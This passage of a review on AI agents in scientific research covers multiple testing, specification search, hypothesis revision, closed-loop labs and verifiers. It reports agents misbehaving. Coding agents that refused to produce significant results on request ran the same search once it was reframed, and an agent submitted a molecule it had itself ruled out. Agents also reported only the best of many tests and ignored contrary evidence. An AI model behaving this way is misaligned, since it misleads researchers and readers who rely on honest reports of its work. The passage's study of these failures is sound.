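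These percentages are less certain than they look because the judge also marked nearly all of the same reports as having changed only in tone, a label meant for reports whose conclusion was still correct. The experiment suggests that obvious flaws in the data offer some protection against wrong conclusions. When another variable clearly explained the apparent effect, none of the 120 reports got the main conclusion wrong under any prompt.

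Refusing an openly improper request is not enough protection either. Balani and Panda describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents refused to produce significant results on request, calling it misconduct, but carried out the same search when the prompt presented it as a way of reporting uncertainty.

### Twenty tests and one false positive

Even without pressure from the user, an agent can mislead by running many tests and reporting only the best result. With 20 independent tests and no real effect, the risk of at least one false positive is 64 per cent, as calculated earlier (1 − 0.95²⁰), but a reader who sees only the significant test will assume it was 5 per cent.

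Kucharski's *The era of the statisticAIn?* shows how easily an agent can report a pattern that may be due to chance. Kucharski gave Claude Code data on 100 people and asked whether there were any interesting patterns. It compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest significant finding, that people with more education had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). Nine variables form 36 pairs. If no variables were related and the tests were independent, the lowest of the 36 p-values would be 0.019 or less about half the time.

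The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, and the chance of any false positive falls back to about 5 per cent. Kucharski's result would pass only if the agent had run at most two tests. Kosmos applied this correction in the heart-disease project, with a threshold of 0.0000352, which corresponds to about 1,420 tests.

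The correction makes real effects harder to detect. A test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the 0.05 threshold has about a 41 per cent chance at 0.0025. When researchers can tolerate some false leads, they often control the false discovery rate instead, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results they report.

Either method requires an honest count of the tests. Pre-registration helps because it fixes the hypothesis, the main test and the rules for excluding data in advance, so readers can tell the planned test from later exploration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) extends the idea to studies of agents, where researchers can also vary the model, the prompt, the number of retries and the way software reads the answers. With two options for each, there are 16 versions of the experiment.

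Pre-registration would stop researchers from choosing between measuring volume in dollars and in shares after they had seen both results, but they would still have to decide which to use.

Another safeguard is a negative control, a dataset in which there should be nothing to find. *OpenScientist* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) included randomised data in its test of an agent on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. It reports that the agent distinguished real patterns from the randomised data, and that the agent's hypotheses held up in data from a separate group of patients. Miao and colleagues' agents failed a similar check because their beliefs still affected the results on shuffled data.

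Agents also learn from a literature that has been selected in this way. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, examined about 100,000 political science articles and found that fewer than 2 per cent of those using statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts. An agent that treats such abstracts as a fair sample of all the tests researchers ran will overestimate how often effects exist.

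### Reporting the whole range

The agents that make selective analysis cheap can also show how much a conclusion depends on the chosen method. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among other acceptable analyses of the same data:

m = 2 × min[P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t)]

Here t is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a large collection produced by agents. If 1 per cent of those analyses give a result of t or higher, m is 0.02. An m-value is like a p-value, except that it considers how the result might have differed with a different analysis instead of different data.

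If human researchers' reports were typical of the agents' collection, 5 per cent would have m-values below 0.05. In the immigration study with human researchers, 13.5 per cent did, which Miao and colleagues consider consistent with selective reporting. But an expert who chose a better method than most agents could also get a low m-value, and about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that did not appear in the agents' collection.

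Gao and Xiao use a more systematic approach. One agent lists the choices that an analyst could defend, and another rejects invalid options before anyone has seen the results. The system then runs a grid of analyses that combine the remaining options. They applied it to ten published studies for $28 to $96 each. Depending on the study, between 0 and 78 per cent of analyses kept both the direction and the statistical significance of the main result. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58 per cent of analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2 per cent of those that used an alternative.

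These shares depend on which options the agents included, and every combination counts equally, even if one is much better suited to the question, so the shares are not probabilities that the conclusions are true. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) asks what a reader should conclude from such an exercise and warns that nuance may be lost. The results are most useful for identifying which choices affect the conclusions, so that researchers can argue about those choices directly.

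### What data-analysis benchmarks measure

Most current scores come from tests that compare an agent's numbers with published ones. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 social-science papers whose results people had already reproduced. For the three best agents, more than 85 per cent of the coefficients had the same sign as the originals, and more than 70 per cent fell within the original 95 per cent confidence intervals. Guessing would get about half the signs right, so the confidence-interval figure is more informative.

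The score also depends heavily on what the agent receives. Alizadeh and colleagues asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 coefficients from an earlier immigration paper. With the original code, both matched all the estimates. With only a description of the methods, they got almost none exactly right, but they matched the sign and significance of 69 per cent (Claude Code) and 78 per cent (Codex). Part of the problem was missing information. For instance, neither the paper nor its supplement explained how the researchers had handled 999,996, a code that meant "no answer" in the income data.

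*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) introduces a larger benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, with 221 tasks from 54 papers. The benchmark supplies the original data and code, so it mainly tests whether agents can get an existing analysis to run. The paper leaves the choice of method and the correctness of the conclusions to future work.

A perfect score on such a test would not make the original conclusion reliable. Gao and Xiao's system reproduced the main estimates of all ten papers, but for two of them, none of the alternative analyses supported the published conclusion. The published results may also contain a mistake. In the immigration paper, one of the 72 coefficients had two stars for statistical significance when its test statistic justified only one, so an agent that reproduced the analysis correctly would not match the printed table.

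## Revising hypotheses and closing the loop

After analyzing its results, an agent must decide what to revise before the next experiment. This is hardest when a prediction fails, because the failure can have several causes.

### When a prediction fails

In the yeast case, the agent started with a probability of 0.5 for nutrient shortage, 0.3 for faulty regulation and 0.2 for failed respiration. It chose test A, which adds the nutrient to the glucose medium, because that test had the highest expected information gain. Suppose the strain grows no faster than before. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each hypothesis h after a result y:

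P(h | y) = P(y | h) P(h) / Σ P(y | h′) P(h′)

The sum runs over all the hypotheses. The chance of seeing no improvement was 0.1 under nutrient shortage and 0.9 under each of the other two. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.05, 0.27 and 0.18, which add up to 0.50. Dividing each by that total gives the revised probabilities, 0.10, 0.54 and 0.36. Adam also revised the probabilities of its hypotheses after experiments, according to King.

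The new probabilities change the ranking of the tests. Repeating test A is now expected to yield 0.21 bits of information, while test B, which moves the strain to glycerol, is expected to yield 0.49. Test B was the weaker choice at the start, but it distinguishes between the two explanations that are now most probable.

This calculation assumes that the assay worked. Suppose that it fails one time in five, perhaps because the nutrient has degraded, and that a failed assay never shows an improvement. The chance of seeing no improvement is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 under nutrient shortage and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92 under each of the other two hypotheses. The probabilities of the three hypotheses move only to about 0.23, 0.46 and 0.31, and the chance that the assay failed rises from one in five to one in three.

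The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem in 1906. A hypothesis H predicts an observation O only with the help of auxiliary assumptions A. If O does not occur, H or A must be false, but logic alone cannot determine which. Bayes' rule makes the problem manageable by weighing each possible explanation according to how well it accounts for the result. But the agent needs a reasonable estimate of how often the assay fails, and it assigns no probability to a fault it has not thought of.

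Repeating the test helps only if the repeat does not share the suspected fault. The table shows the probabilities if the agent uses the same bottle twice, and if it adds a control strain that is known to need the nutrient and always responds when the assay works.

| What the agent has seen | Nutrient shortage | Faulty regulation | Failed respiration | Assay at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No result yet | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
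| No improvement | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| No improvement twice, same bottle | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| No improvement, but the control strain responds | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0 |
| No improvement in either strain | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 |

A second failure with the same bottle is mostly further evidence that something is wrong with the bottle. The control strain shows whether the assay worked, so the agent knows whether to revise its hypotheses or repair its experiment.

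### How often agents revise

Duhem's problem also lets an investigator protect a favourite hypothesis by blaming a failed prediction on something else. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that did this. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. One signal in the simulation came from six hydrogen atoms, but the corresponding signal in the measured spectrum came from three. The agent wrote that the molecule could not be an isopropyl ester, then submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer on the grounds that simulations can have errors.

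Simulations have errors, but an error in the number of hydrogens is unlikely because that number follows directly from the molecule's structure. The agent could also have tested its explanation by simulating a compound with a known spectrum.

The April 2026 study covers more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly require the agent to follow a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. Others require it to form and test hypotheses. For example, it may have to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents, or work out a hidden network of resistors by measuring the resistance between pairs of points.

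To study the reasoning, Ríos-García and colleagues sampled 626 traces. A language model marked each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement and commitment in a trace, then linked them, for example by noting that a piece of evidence contradicted a hypothesis. The researchers searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. In 68 per cent of traces the agent ignored evidence it had gathered, and in 26 per cent it revised a belief because of a refutation. Only 7 per cent contained several independent tests of the same hypothesis.

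The averages conceal large differences between the three models. The table gives the percentage of traces with each pattern.

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence ignored | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Belief revised after a refutation | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| No hypothesis ever revised | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Hypothesis left untested | 48 | 44 | 72 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best on the tasks and revised its beliefs most often, but it also ignored evidence most often. One likely reason is that it made more tool calls. A trace counts as ignoring evidence if it contains even one unused result, so an agent that gathers more evidence has more chances to leave a result unused. The 68 per cent is therefore the share of traces with at least one unused result, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. The 26 per cent is also limited because it includes traces in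 which the agent had no reason to revise its hypothesis, since nothing contradicted it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under study, assigned the labels. Three experts reviewed its labels on 25 traces and agreed with 95.7 per cent of them, so most of the labels it assigned are probably sound. Missing links are a bigger concern, because its instructions were to leave out any link that the text did not explicitly support. An agent that used a result without saying so would therefore appear to have ignored it.

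One of the study's examples suggests that this happened with revisions too. GPT-4o mistook a folder for a file while setting up a simulation, and the labels show no revision. But a later version of its script pointed to a file inside the folder, so the agent had apparently corrected the mistake without saying so.

Ríos-García and colleagues also measured how often an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. For identifying ions and molecules, this rate fell below 5 per cent within four to six attempts. The low rate matters to anyone who needs dependable results, but it is not separate evidence of bad reasoning. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed four times in a row about 6 per cent of the time, and five times in a row about 3 per cent of the time.

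In another experiment, the researchers gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to improve performance on procedural tasks. On tasks that required identifying ions or molecules, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. This result is better evidence of a real weakness because it does not depend on how a model labelled the traces.

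GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two models from 2025, so the percentages do not describe the agents of late 2026. The study's method is still useful because it can show when an agent reached a correct answer by ignoring contrary evidence.

### Three ways to make revision explicit

Several groups have tried to improve revision by changing the scaffold. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) proposes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which gives an agent a register of its hypotheses. Each entry has a statement, a probability and a log that the agent can add to but not erase. The agent must attach evidence to change a probability, and if the evidence comes from a calculation, it must first certify that the method was adequate and the result valid. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or above, and as refuted only at 0.2 or below.

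In the yeast example, these rules would let the agent reject the nutrient-shortage hypothesis at 0.10 but not at 0.23, so a one-in-five chance of a faulty assay would be enough to keep the hypothesis open.

In this protocol, the agent states a new probability and gives a reason instead of calculating the probability with Bayes' rule, so the number may reflect the evidence poorly. The agent also certifies its own evidence, and Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest giving that job to a separate auditor.

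They tested the protocol on questions about crystals. A machine-learned model of the forces between atoms favours one crystal structure for some compounds and another for others, and the agent had to find out which compounds go with which structure and explain the pattern. In one case, it gave a probability of 0.50 to an explanation based on a crystal distortion that certain electrons can cause. Tests reduced that to 0.14. The agent then refined the explanation and gave the new version a probability of 0.58, which further tests reduced to 0.18. Both refutations are easy to find in the register, whereas a reader of an ordinary trace would have to piece them together.

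Takahara and Mizoguchi also compared three runs of an agent using the protocol with three runs of an agent that planned, acted and replanned. Both agents used GPT-5.5. Of the planning agent's classified steps, 83 per cent were tests and none were belief updates, while the agent with the protocol went through the whole cycle. But the protocol supplies a tool for updating beliefs, and each successful use counts as an update. The comparison therefore shows that the agent used the tool, but it doesn't establish that its conclusions were more accurate.

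The probabilities give some cause for concern. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported, so the agent may have been right to be confident, or it may have tested these hypotheses too gently. Hypotheses that it made by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, which already meets the threshold for support.

Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) address a related problem in *Stateful Discovery*. An agent exploring a dataset may forget how weak its evidence was and later report a guess as a finding. Their scaffold, StatefulDiscovery, stores observations, hypotheses, evidence and unresolved doubts outside the conversation. Each line of investigation has a main hypothesis, alternatives, and checks for errors in the data or method, so the agent in effect writes down some of Duhem's auxiliary assumptions before running the test.

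For example, the agent noticed that reading faster seemed to reduce accuracy more in dyslexic readers than in others. It tested this, found a significant effect, and ruled out differences between the pages as the explanation. But the effect was not clearly stable when the agent repeatedly resampled the data, so it worded its claim cautiously.

Chen and colleagues gave several agents, all running on Qwen3.5-plus, 40 datasets and no question to answer. A language model scored each claim the agents made from 1 to 5 for how well the evidence supported it and from 1 to 5 for how much it added to a basic analysis. A claim counted as high-quality if it scored at least 4 on both.

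| Agent | Evidence score | Value score | High-quality claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| StatefulDiscovery | 3.76 | 3.09 | 64 of 261 (24.5%) |
| StatefulDiscovery without stored records | 3.11 | 3.27 | 24 of 184 (13.0%) |
| SAGA, the closest rival | 3.80 | 2.66 | 52 of 250 (20.8%) |
| Plain coding agent | 4.22 | 2.47 | 47 of 381 (12.3%) |

The lead over SAGA is small enough that it could be due to chance. Comparing the agent with and without stored records is more useful, because the rest of the scaffold stayed the same and the share of high-quality claims nearly doubled. The records helped the agent match its claims to its evidence, though the plain agent's claims were still better supported on average. StatefulDiscovery makes more ambitious claims, which are harder to support.

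The scores depend on the model used as the judge. Two human annotators checked samples of the claims, and the model's scores were within one point of their average for 86 per cent of the evidence ratings and 92 per cent of the value ratings. A one-point difference can decide whether a claim counts as high-quality, so the totals are approximate.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a third system, deals with Duhem's problem most directly. It studies how AI models work internally. After each experiment, a verification agent checks that the reported numbers come from completed runs and tests whether a supported conclusion holds with other methods, datasets or models. If there is a problem, an iteration agent decides where the fault lies, using a review by a different model. It returns a faulty hypothesis to the agent that proposed it, and a faulty experiment to the agent that ran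 it. The cycle ends when the conclusion is reliable or the revision budget runs out.

To test how reliably Mechanist runs experiments, Wang and colleagues gave it the main claims of 16 recent papers, but not the papers or their code. Human experts scored its work between 83 and 92 per cent on four measures, from the use of data to the analysis of results. These scores were about 9 to 13 per cent higher than Claude Code's.

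The scores apply to the whole system, which includes a library of 32 research methods, so they do not show how much the sorting of faults contributed. The test also exercised only half of that sorting, because if the published claims were true, every failure came from the experiment and no hypothesis needed revision. A fuller test would include some false claims, to see whether Mechanist abandons them.

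### Whether the scaffold matters

Ríos-García and colleagues cast doubt on the assumption behind all three remedies, that a better scaffold leads to better research. In their statistical analysis, the model's reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation in success, while the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5 per cent. They conclude that scaffolds alone cannot repair the faults in reasoning, and that developers will have to train models to reason better.

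But the 1.5 per cent depends on which scaffolds the study compared. It tested two simple ones that ran a model in a loop with the same tools and differed mainly in how the model wrote its tool calls. Neither kept a register of hypotheses or used a second agent to check the work. Two very similar scaffolds can't explain much variation, however important scaffolds are in general. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge that their scores describe minimal scaffolds, so their broader conclusion is too strong.

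The StatefulDiscovery comparison is the best evidence against the finding about reasoning, since removing the stored records made a clear difference with the same model, but it does not refute that finding. Chen and colleagues measured the quality of final claims, not how often the agent ignored evidence or responded to a refutation. Takahara and Mizoguchi measured the steps of reasoning but did not compare the accuracy of the answers. Running the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol on the ion and resistor tasks, with the models from the original study, would test the disagreement much more directly.

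The protocol's results suggest that the model and the scaffold depend on each other. With GPT-5.5, the agent proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses on one task and resolved all of them. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, it proposed 6.7 and left 36 per cent unresolved. With the older GPT-4.1, it proposed four, and in one of three runs it carried out calculations but never attached the results to a hypothesis.

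### The AI Scientist and its workshop paper

A complete research loop also needs a way to judge its final product. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version of The AI Scientist. It can choose more freely what to investigate within a broad topic but still works only in computer science, according to UBC's *Researchers create an "AI Scientist" that conducts its own scientific research* (2026).

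The developers submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Sakana AI, the company behind the system, says that nobody edited the papers and that human reviewers assessed them blind. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance. The other two scored too low, and none of the three met the main conference's standard.

The workshop accepted about 70 per cent of submissions, according to AcademicJobs' *AI Research Automation*. If each of the three papers had that chance, the most likely outcome would be two acceptances, and one or none would happen about a fifth of the time. The test shows that the system can write a paper that satisfies workshop reviewers, but three papers are too few to show how it compares with the people who usually submit to such workshops.

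Acceptance also reveals little about how the system revises its hypotheses, because reviewers see the finished paper and do not normally repeat the experiments or read the trace.

### A yeast laboratory at Chalmers

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a system that tests its hypotheses on living yeast. The university's September announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), calls it a closed-loop laboratory that refines its understanding as new evidence arrives. The underlying paper, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026, with King as senior author), shows which parts of that loop ran and how the predictions turned out.

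A logic program and a statistical model, rather than a language model, generated the 1,933 hypotheses. The logic program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns, and the statistical model linked those patterns to amino acid levels in yeast cells. One pattern was that strains with low resistance to lithium tend to contain less arginine, which suggests that extra arginine might protect yeast from lithium. Language-model agents then designed the experiments and wrote them in a form that machines could carry out.

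Robots grew yeast with a harmful chemical, a nutrient or both, and recorded how well it grew. They also tested a different nutrient as a control, because the hypothesis would not be supported if any nutrient could produce the same effect. A mass spectrometer then measured the substances inside the cells. The table lists all nine hypotheses, each stated as the effect of the added nutrient on the yeast's resistance to the chemical.

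| Nutrient and source of stress | Predicted effect | Observed effect | Specific to the nutrient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine and caffeine | Lower resistance | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate and spermine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate and formic acid | Lower | Higher | No |
| Glutamine and acetic acid | Higher | Lower | No |
| Lysine and concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| Arginine and lithium | Higher | Unclear | No |
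| Proline and lactic acid | Higher | Unclear | No |
| Aminoadipate and formic acid | Higher | Higher | Yes |
| Proline and formic acid | Lower | Unclear | No |

Three predictions were right and specific to the nutrient. In three of the others, the effect was the opposite of what the system predicted, so it predicted the direction of the six clear effects no better than chance. Six results are too few to judge its hypotheses in general, but they are stronger evidence that it can find interactions than that it can predict them.

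Each hypothesis also assumed that adding a nutrient would raise its level inside the cells and that this increase would change the cells' resistance. Because the laboratory measured both, the results could sometimes show which assumption had failed. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that in three cases, including glutamate and spermine, the nutrient did not build up inside the cells as intended. The prediction about spermine came true, but the proposed explanation did not hold, and they suspect that another substance made from glutamate was responsible. Of the nine hypotheses, only the one about arginine and caffeine was right about both the level in the cells and the effect on growth.

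The hypothesis that closed the loop was about aminoadipate. After the first formic acid experiment, a statistical model ranked the substances in the cells by how well they predicted growth. Aminoadipate was the highest-ranked substance the laboratory had in stock, so it became the subject of the next hypothesis. In the new experiment, it partly protected the yeast. For each millimole per litre, growth was about 7 per cent higher than the separate effects of the two chemicals would predict.

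Brunnsåker and colleagues present this as a new discovery but caution that aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to yeast. If either one alone nearly stops growth, adding the other can't reduce it much further, which could look like protection. The amount of aminoadipate measured in the cells also changed in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The protective effect therefore needs an independent test, preferably at lower doses.

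The last hypothesis, on proline and formic acid, did not need a new experiment because proline had served as the control in the aminoadipate test, so the database already held the relevant results. They showed no drop in resistance, and the system moved the hypothesis down its list. Few systems reuse their own negative results like this, though it takes less work than most forms of revision.

People still prepared the stock solutions, moved some of the plates, carried files between machines that were not on a network and reviewed each experiment for safety. These tasks required little scientific judgement. A more important limit is that only one of the nine hypotheses came from the laboratory's own results. The study shows that the loop can close, but not whether the hypotheses would improve over many rounds.

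### An audit of nine closed loops

Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems and found that nine use their results to shape what they do next. A system can do this without learning anything about the world, so they distinguish loops by what drives the next step. They call a loop externally validated only if a physical measurement or an independent checker determines whether the system revises its next hypothesis, and mechanical if the system's own score prompts another run.

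They classed seven of the nine loops as mechanical, including both versions of The AI Scientist. The eighth was Claw AI Lab, whose developers claimed a closed loop, but the released material did not show how the feedback worked. Only CAMEO, a 2020 materials laboratory that predates agents based on language models, passed. It used physical measurements to choose each new experiment.

Two newer systems came close to closing the loop. The final candidate from ChatBattery, which searches for battery materials, was made in a laboratory, but the result did not guide the earlier rounds. MASTER, another materials system, improved a computed score, and a human expert reviewed the outcome afterwards.

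Some of these classifications are open to dispute. LLM-AutoSciLab, the agent that looks for experiments where its hypotheses predict different results, counts as mechanical under the rule, but it revises its equations using data from a simulator whose output it can't control. Such data is weaker evidence than a real-world measurement but stronger than a system's grade of its own paper. The autonomy labels are also uncertain. A second person who classified ten of the systems agreed with the original label for only five, although that person had read only the abstracts.

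The audit concentrates on AI research done in software, with five systems from other fields for contrast, so it can't show that validated loops are absent elsewhere. Those five don't include the Chalmers laboratory, whose aminoadipate result appears to meet the rule because measurements on real yeast led to the next hypothesis. Robin, from the developers of Kosmos, is another likely case. According to *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems*, it proposed treatments for a common cause of blindness, laboratory tests confirmed some of them, and it used data from a follow-up experiment to suggest how one of the treatments might work.

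## Which phases gain most from automation

Most research groups cannot automate the whole cycle at once, so they have to decide where to start. Zhou and colleagues rank five activities by how hard they are to automate, splitting the execution of experiments into using existing tools and creating new ones.

| Activity | Difficulty | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Very low | The agent calls existing functions with well-defined inputs and outputs |
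| Result analysis and refinement | Low | The data limit what the agent has to consider |
| Experimental design | Medium | There are many possible designs, but physical constraints narrow them down |
| Hypothesis discovery | High | The goal is open-ended and requires new ideas |
| Tool creation | Very high | The agent must invent something and make it work reliably |

### Entropy and dissipation

The ratings use two terms from information theory and physics. Entropy is the uncertainty in a problem, or roughly the number of possibilities an agent has to search. Dissipation is the effort the agent spends on possibilities that lead nowhere. Zhou and colleagues rate each activity's entropy for four kinds of information: what the person wants, written language, code and physical data. They also give each activity an overall rating for dissipation, which they treat as the difficulty of automating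 it.

Entropy is easy to calculate in a narrow problem. The 2004 robot scientist had 360 possible experiments. If each was equally likely to be the best, the uncertainty about which to choose was log₂ 360, or about 8.5 bits. Nobody can calculate it for a goal such as finding a gap in existing research, because there is no list of possible gaps. The ratings by Zhou and colleagues are judgements supported by argument rather than calculation.

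They also say that dissipation is proportional to the number of wrong paths an agent explores, and cite Landauer's principle in support. But that principle concerns the minimum heat a computer must release when it erases one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, which is unrelated to what a failed experiment costs a laboratory.

A more practical measure would include the price of each failure. If a fraction p of the candidates work and each test costs C, an agent that picks candidates at random will on average spend

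D = C × (1 − p) / p

on failures before its first success. Suppose one program in 1,000 works and each test costs a penny. The agent wastes about £10. If one drug in five works and each test costs £20,000, it wastes £80,000. The software search has about 250 times as many dead ends, but they cost far less. The formula also assumes that the agent can recognise a success when it finds one, which is often the harder problem.

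### Checking the ratings

One recent experiment helps check the ratings because it followed agents through entire projects. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions from two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect shifts in the data given to a model for tabular data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and computing time for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

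The low rating for tool use holds up well in software. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers had to fix only one technical fault for them, a bug in the scaffold. But before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about failures had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. When a mistake produces no error message, however, tool use is less predictable than Zhou and colleagues suggest. This happened in the protein campaign with the plate that contained only glucose and ribose.

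Tool creation needs separate ratings for algorithms and physical instruments. AlphaEvolve has already produced new algorithms, an activity that Zhou and colleagues place at the top of the scale, but agents have made much less progress with physical instruments.

The rating for hypothesis discovery is reasonable, but Zhou and colleagues may be wrong to attribute the difficulty to creativity. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the original authors noticed that the agents' candidate hypotheses were similar to their own first ideas, so proposing something plausible was not the main obstacle. Knowing which proposals will work is harder, as the study of executed ideas also suggested.

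Experimental design looks harder than "medium" when the question is open-ended. The agents tested their hypotheses on small synthetic or hand-built datasets and rejected any hypothesis that got a negative result. If a test has only a 30 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that trusts it will discard a true hypothesis 70 per cent of the time. The agents made this worse by starting with their most ambitious ideas, so the weak tests eliminated those first and left the least interesting ones. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

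The rating for result analysis and refinement is the most doubtful. 150 agents with the same trading data reached opposite conclusions about trading volume because they measured it differently, which weakens Zhou and colleagues' argument that the data constrain this task. In Kosmos's reports, interpretations of results were much less accurate than statements about the data analysis. Agents in the study of reasoning traces often ignored evidence they had gathered, which is a problem for refinement.

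Both problems appeared in the project on tabular data. The agent tried six signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that looking inside the model offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". An AI reviewer that the agent consulted had made the same objection. In both projects, the agents typically responded to such criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they needed to rethink the experiments.

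Zhou and colleagues' own levels of autonomy also conflict with the rating. At their fourth level, AI leads hypothesis discovery and experimental design, which they consider harder than analysis, but people still take part in the analysis to make sure the findings are sound. The conflict disappears if the low rating covers only the calculations in the analysis phase, and not interpreting them or choosing what to do next.

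Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first scaffold probably doesn't fully explain them. Stronger models have come out since.

### Where a verifier is available

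The splits within phases suggest that where automation will work depends much less on the phase than on whether a verifier is practical to use on every candidate and sound, meaning that it does not accept wrong answers.

Ding and colleagues find that the best-audited successes of language-model systems combine a generator with an automatic verifier. In formal mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof. FunSearch runs each program that a language model proposes and scores the output. Eureka writes the code that scores a system's behaviour during training, and keeps a new version only if training measurably improves. Ding and colleagues rank such checks in eight tiers, with formal proof checkers at the top, followed by software tests and physical measurements. The bottom three tiers are human judgement, weak signals and a model's own assessment.

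A verifier must be both cheap and sound. Suppose an agent generates 10,000 candidates, of which 10 are right. A verifier that makes no mistakes will pass only those 10. One that also accepts 1 per cent of the wrong candidates will pass about 110, and only one in 11 of them will be right. If a sound verifier costs £2,000 per test, checking every candidate will cost £20 million.

This account explains several results that do not fit the ratings. AlphaEvolve can create new tools because it tests every program it writes. Agents reproduce a regression more reliably than they interpret it, because another program can check the numbers. They can generate many hypotheses but have trouble choosing among them, because the judge is often another language model. The ChemCrow paper reports this problem in chemistry, where GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it graded its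 own work.

A verifier still has to check the right thing. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot check whether the statement captures what the mathematician meant or whether the theorem is worth proving. Software tests have a similar limitation. METR, which evaluates AI models, compared automatic tests with manual review on 18 programming tasks in its *Research Update* (2025). It warned that if models do much better on work a program can grade, their scores will exaggerate how useful they are for other work.

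The reasoning may also be circular, because success is easiest to demonstrate where a verifier exists. A survey of demonstrated successes will therefore find many verifiers even if agents are equally good elsewhere. Experiments with expert graders are needed to test whether agents do better where a verifier exists. The rejected machine-learning papers are some evidence that agents do, since the agents did well at engineering and badly at the parts that required judgement.

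### Mathematics and medicine

If the verifier account is right, the same phase should be much easier to automate in some fields than in others. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares mathematics and program search with biomedicine. In mathematics and program search, a system can check a candidate at negligible cost, often as soon as it generates it. Systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have therefore improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question.

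Testing a program is usually much faster than running a biology experiment. If each candidate program takes one second to test, one processor can test 86,400 a day. The protein campaign by OpenAI and Ginkgo tested thousands of mixtures at once but completed only six rounds in six months, so GPT-5 had few chances to learn from the results. Biological results are also noisy, so a test can fail even when the idea is right.

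Biomedical tasks also differ in how easily they can be automated. An agent can search a database of proteins or rerun an analysis of patient records almost as easily as it can test a program, but it cannot easily find out whether a treatment works. The pattern is reversed in mathematics, where checking a proof is easy but there is no automatic test for whether a conjecture is important.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, extend the contrast to AI research. They think there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with a clear score, so rapid progress on them may be weak evidence of progress on open-ended research.

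Their main evidence for the weaker side is the experiment with the two unpublished papers, which all three of them helped write. It supports the claim that a gap exists, but it cannot show that the gap is growing, because that would require the same kind of test on successive models. They plan to repeat the experiment regularly.

How much the gap matters depends on what AI research mostly consists of. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much progress at leading companies comes from open-ended questions and how much from improving a well-defined score. If most of it comes from improving scores, agents could speed up AI development considerably without being able to write a good paper.

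### How much time one phase can save

A phase that is easy to automate may take little of a project's time. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 10 spent finding a hypothesis, 15 designing the experiment, 50 running it and 25 analysing the results. The table shows the effect of speeding up different parts.

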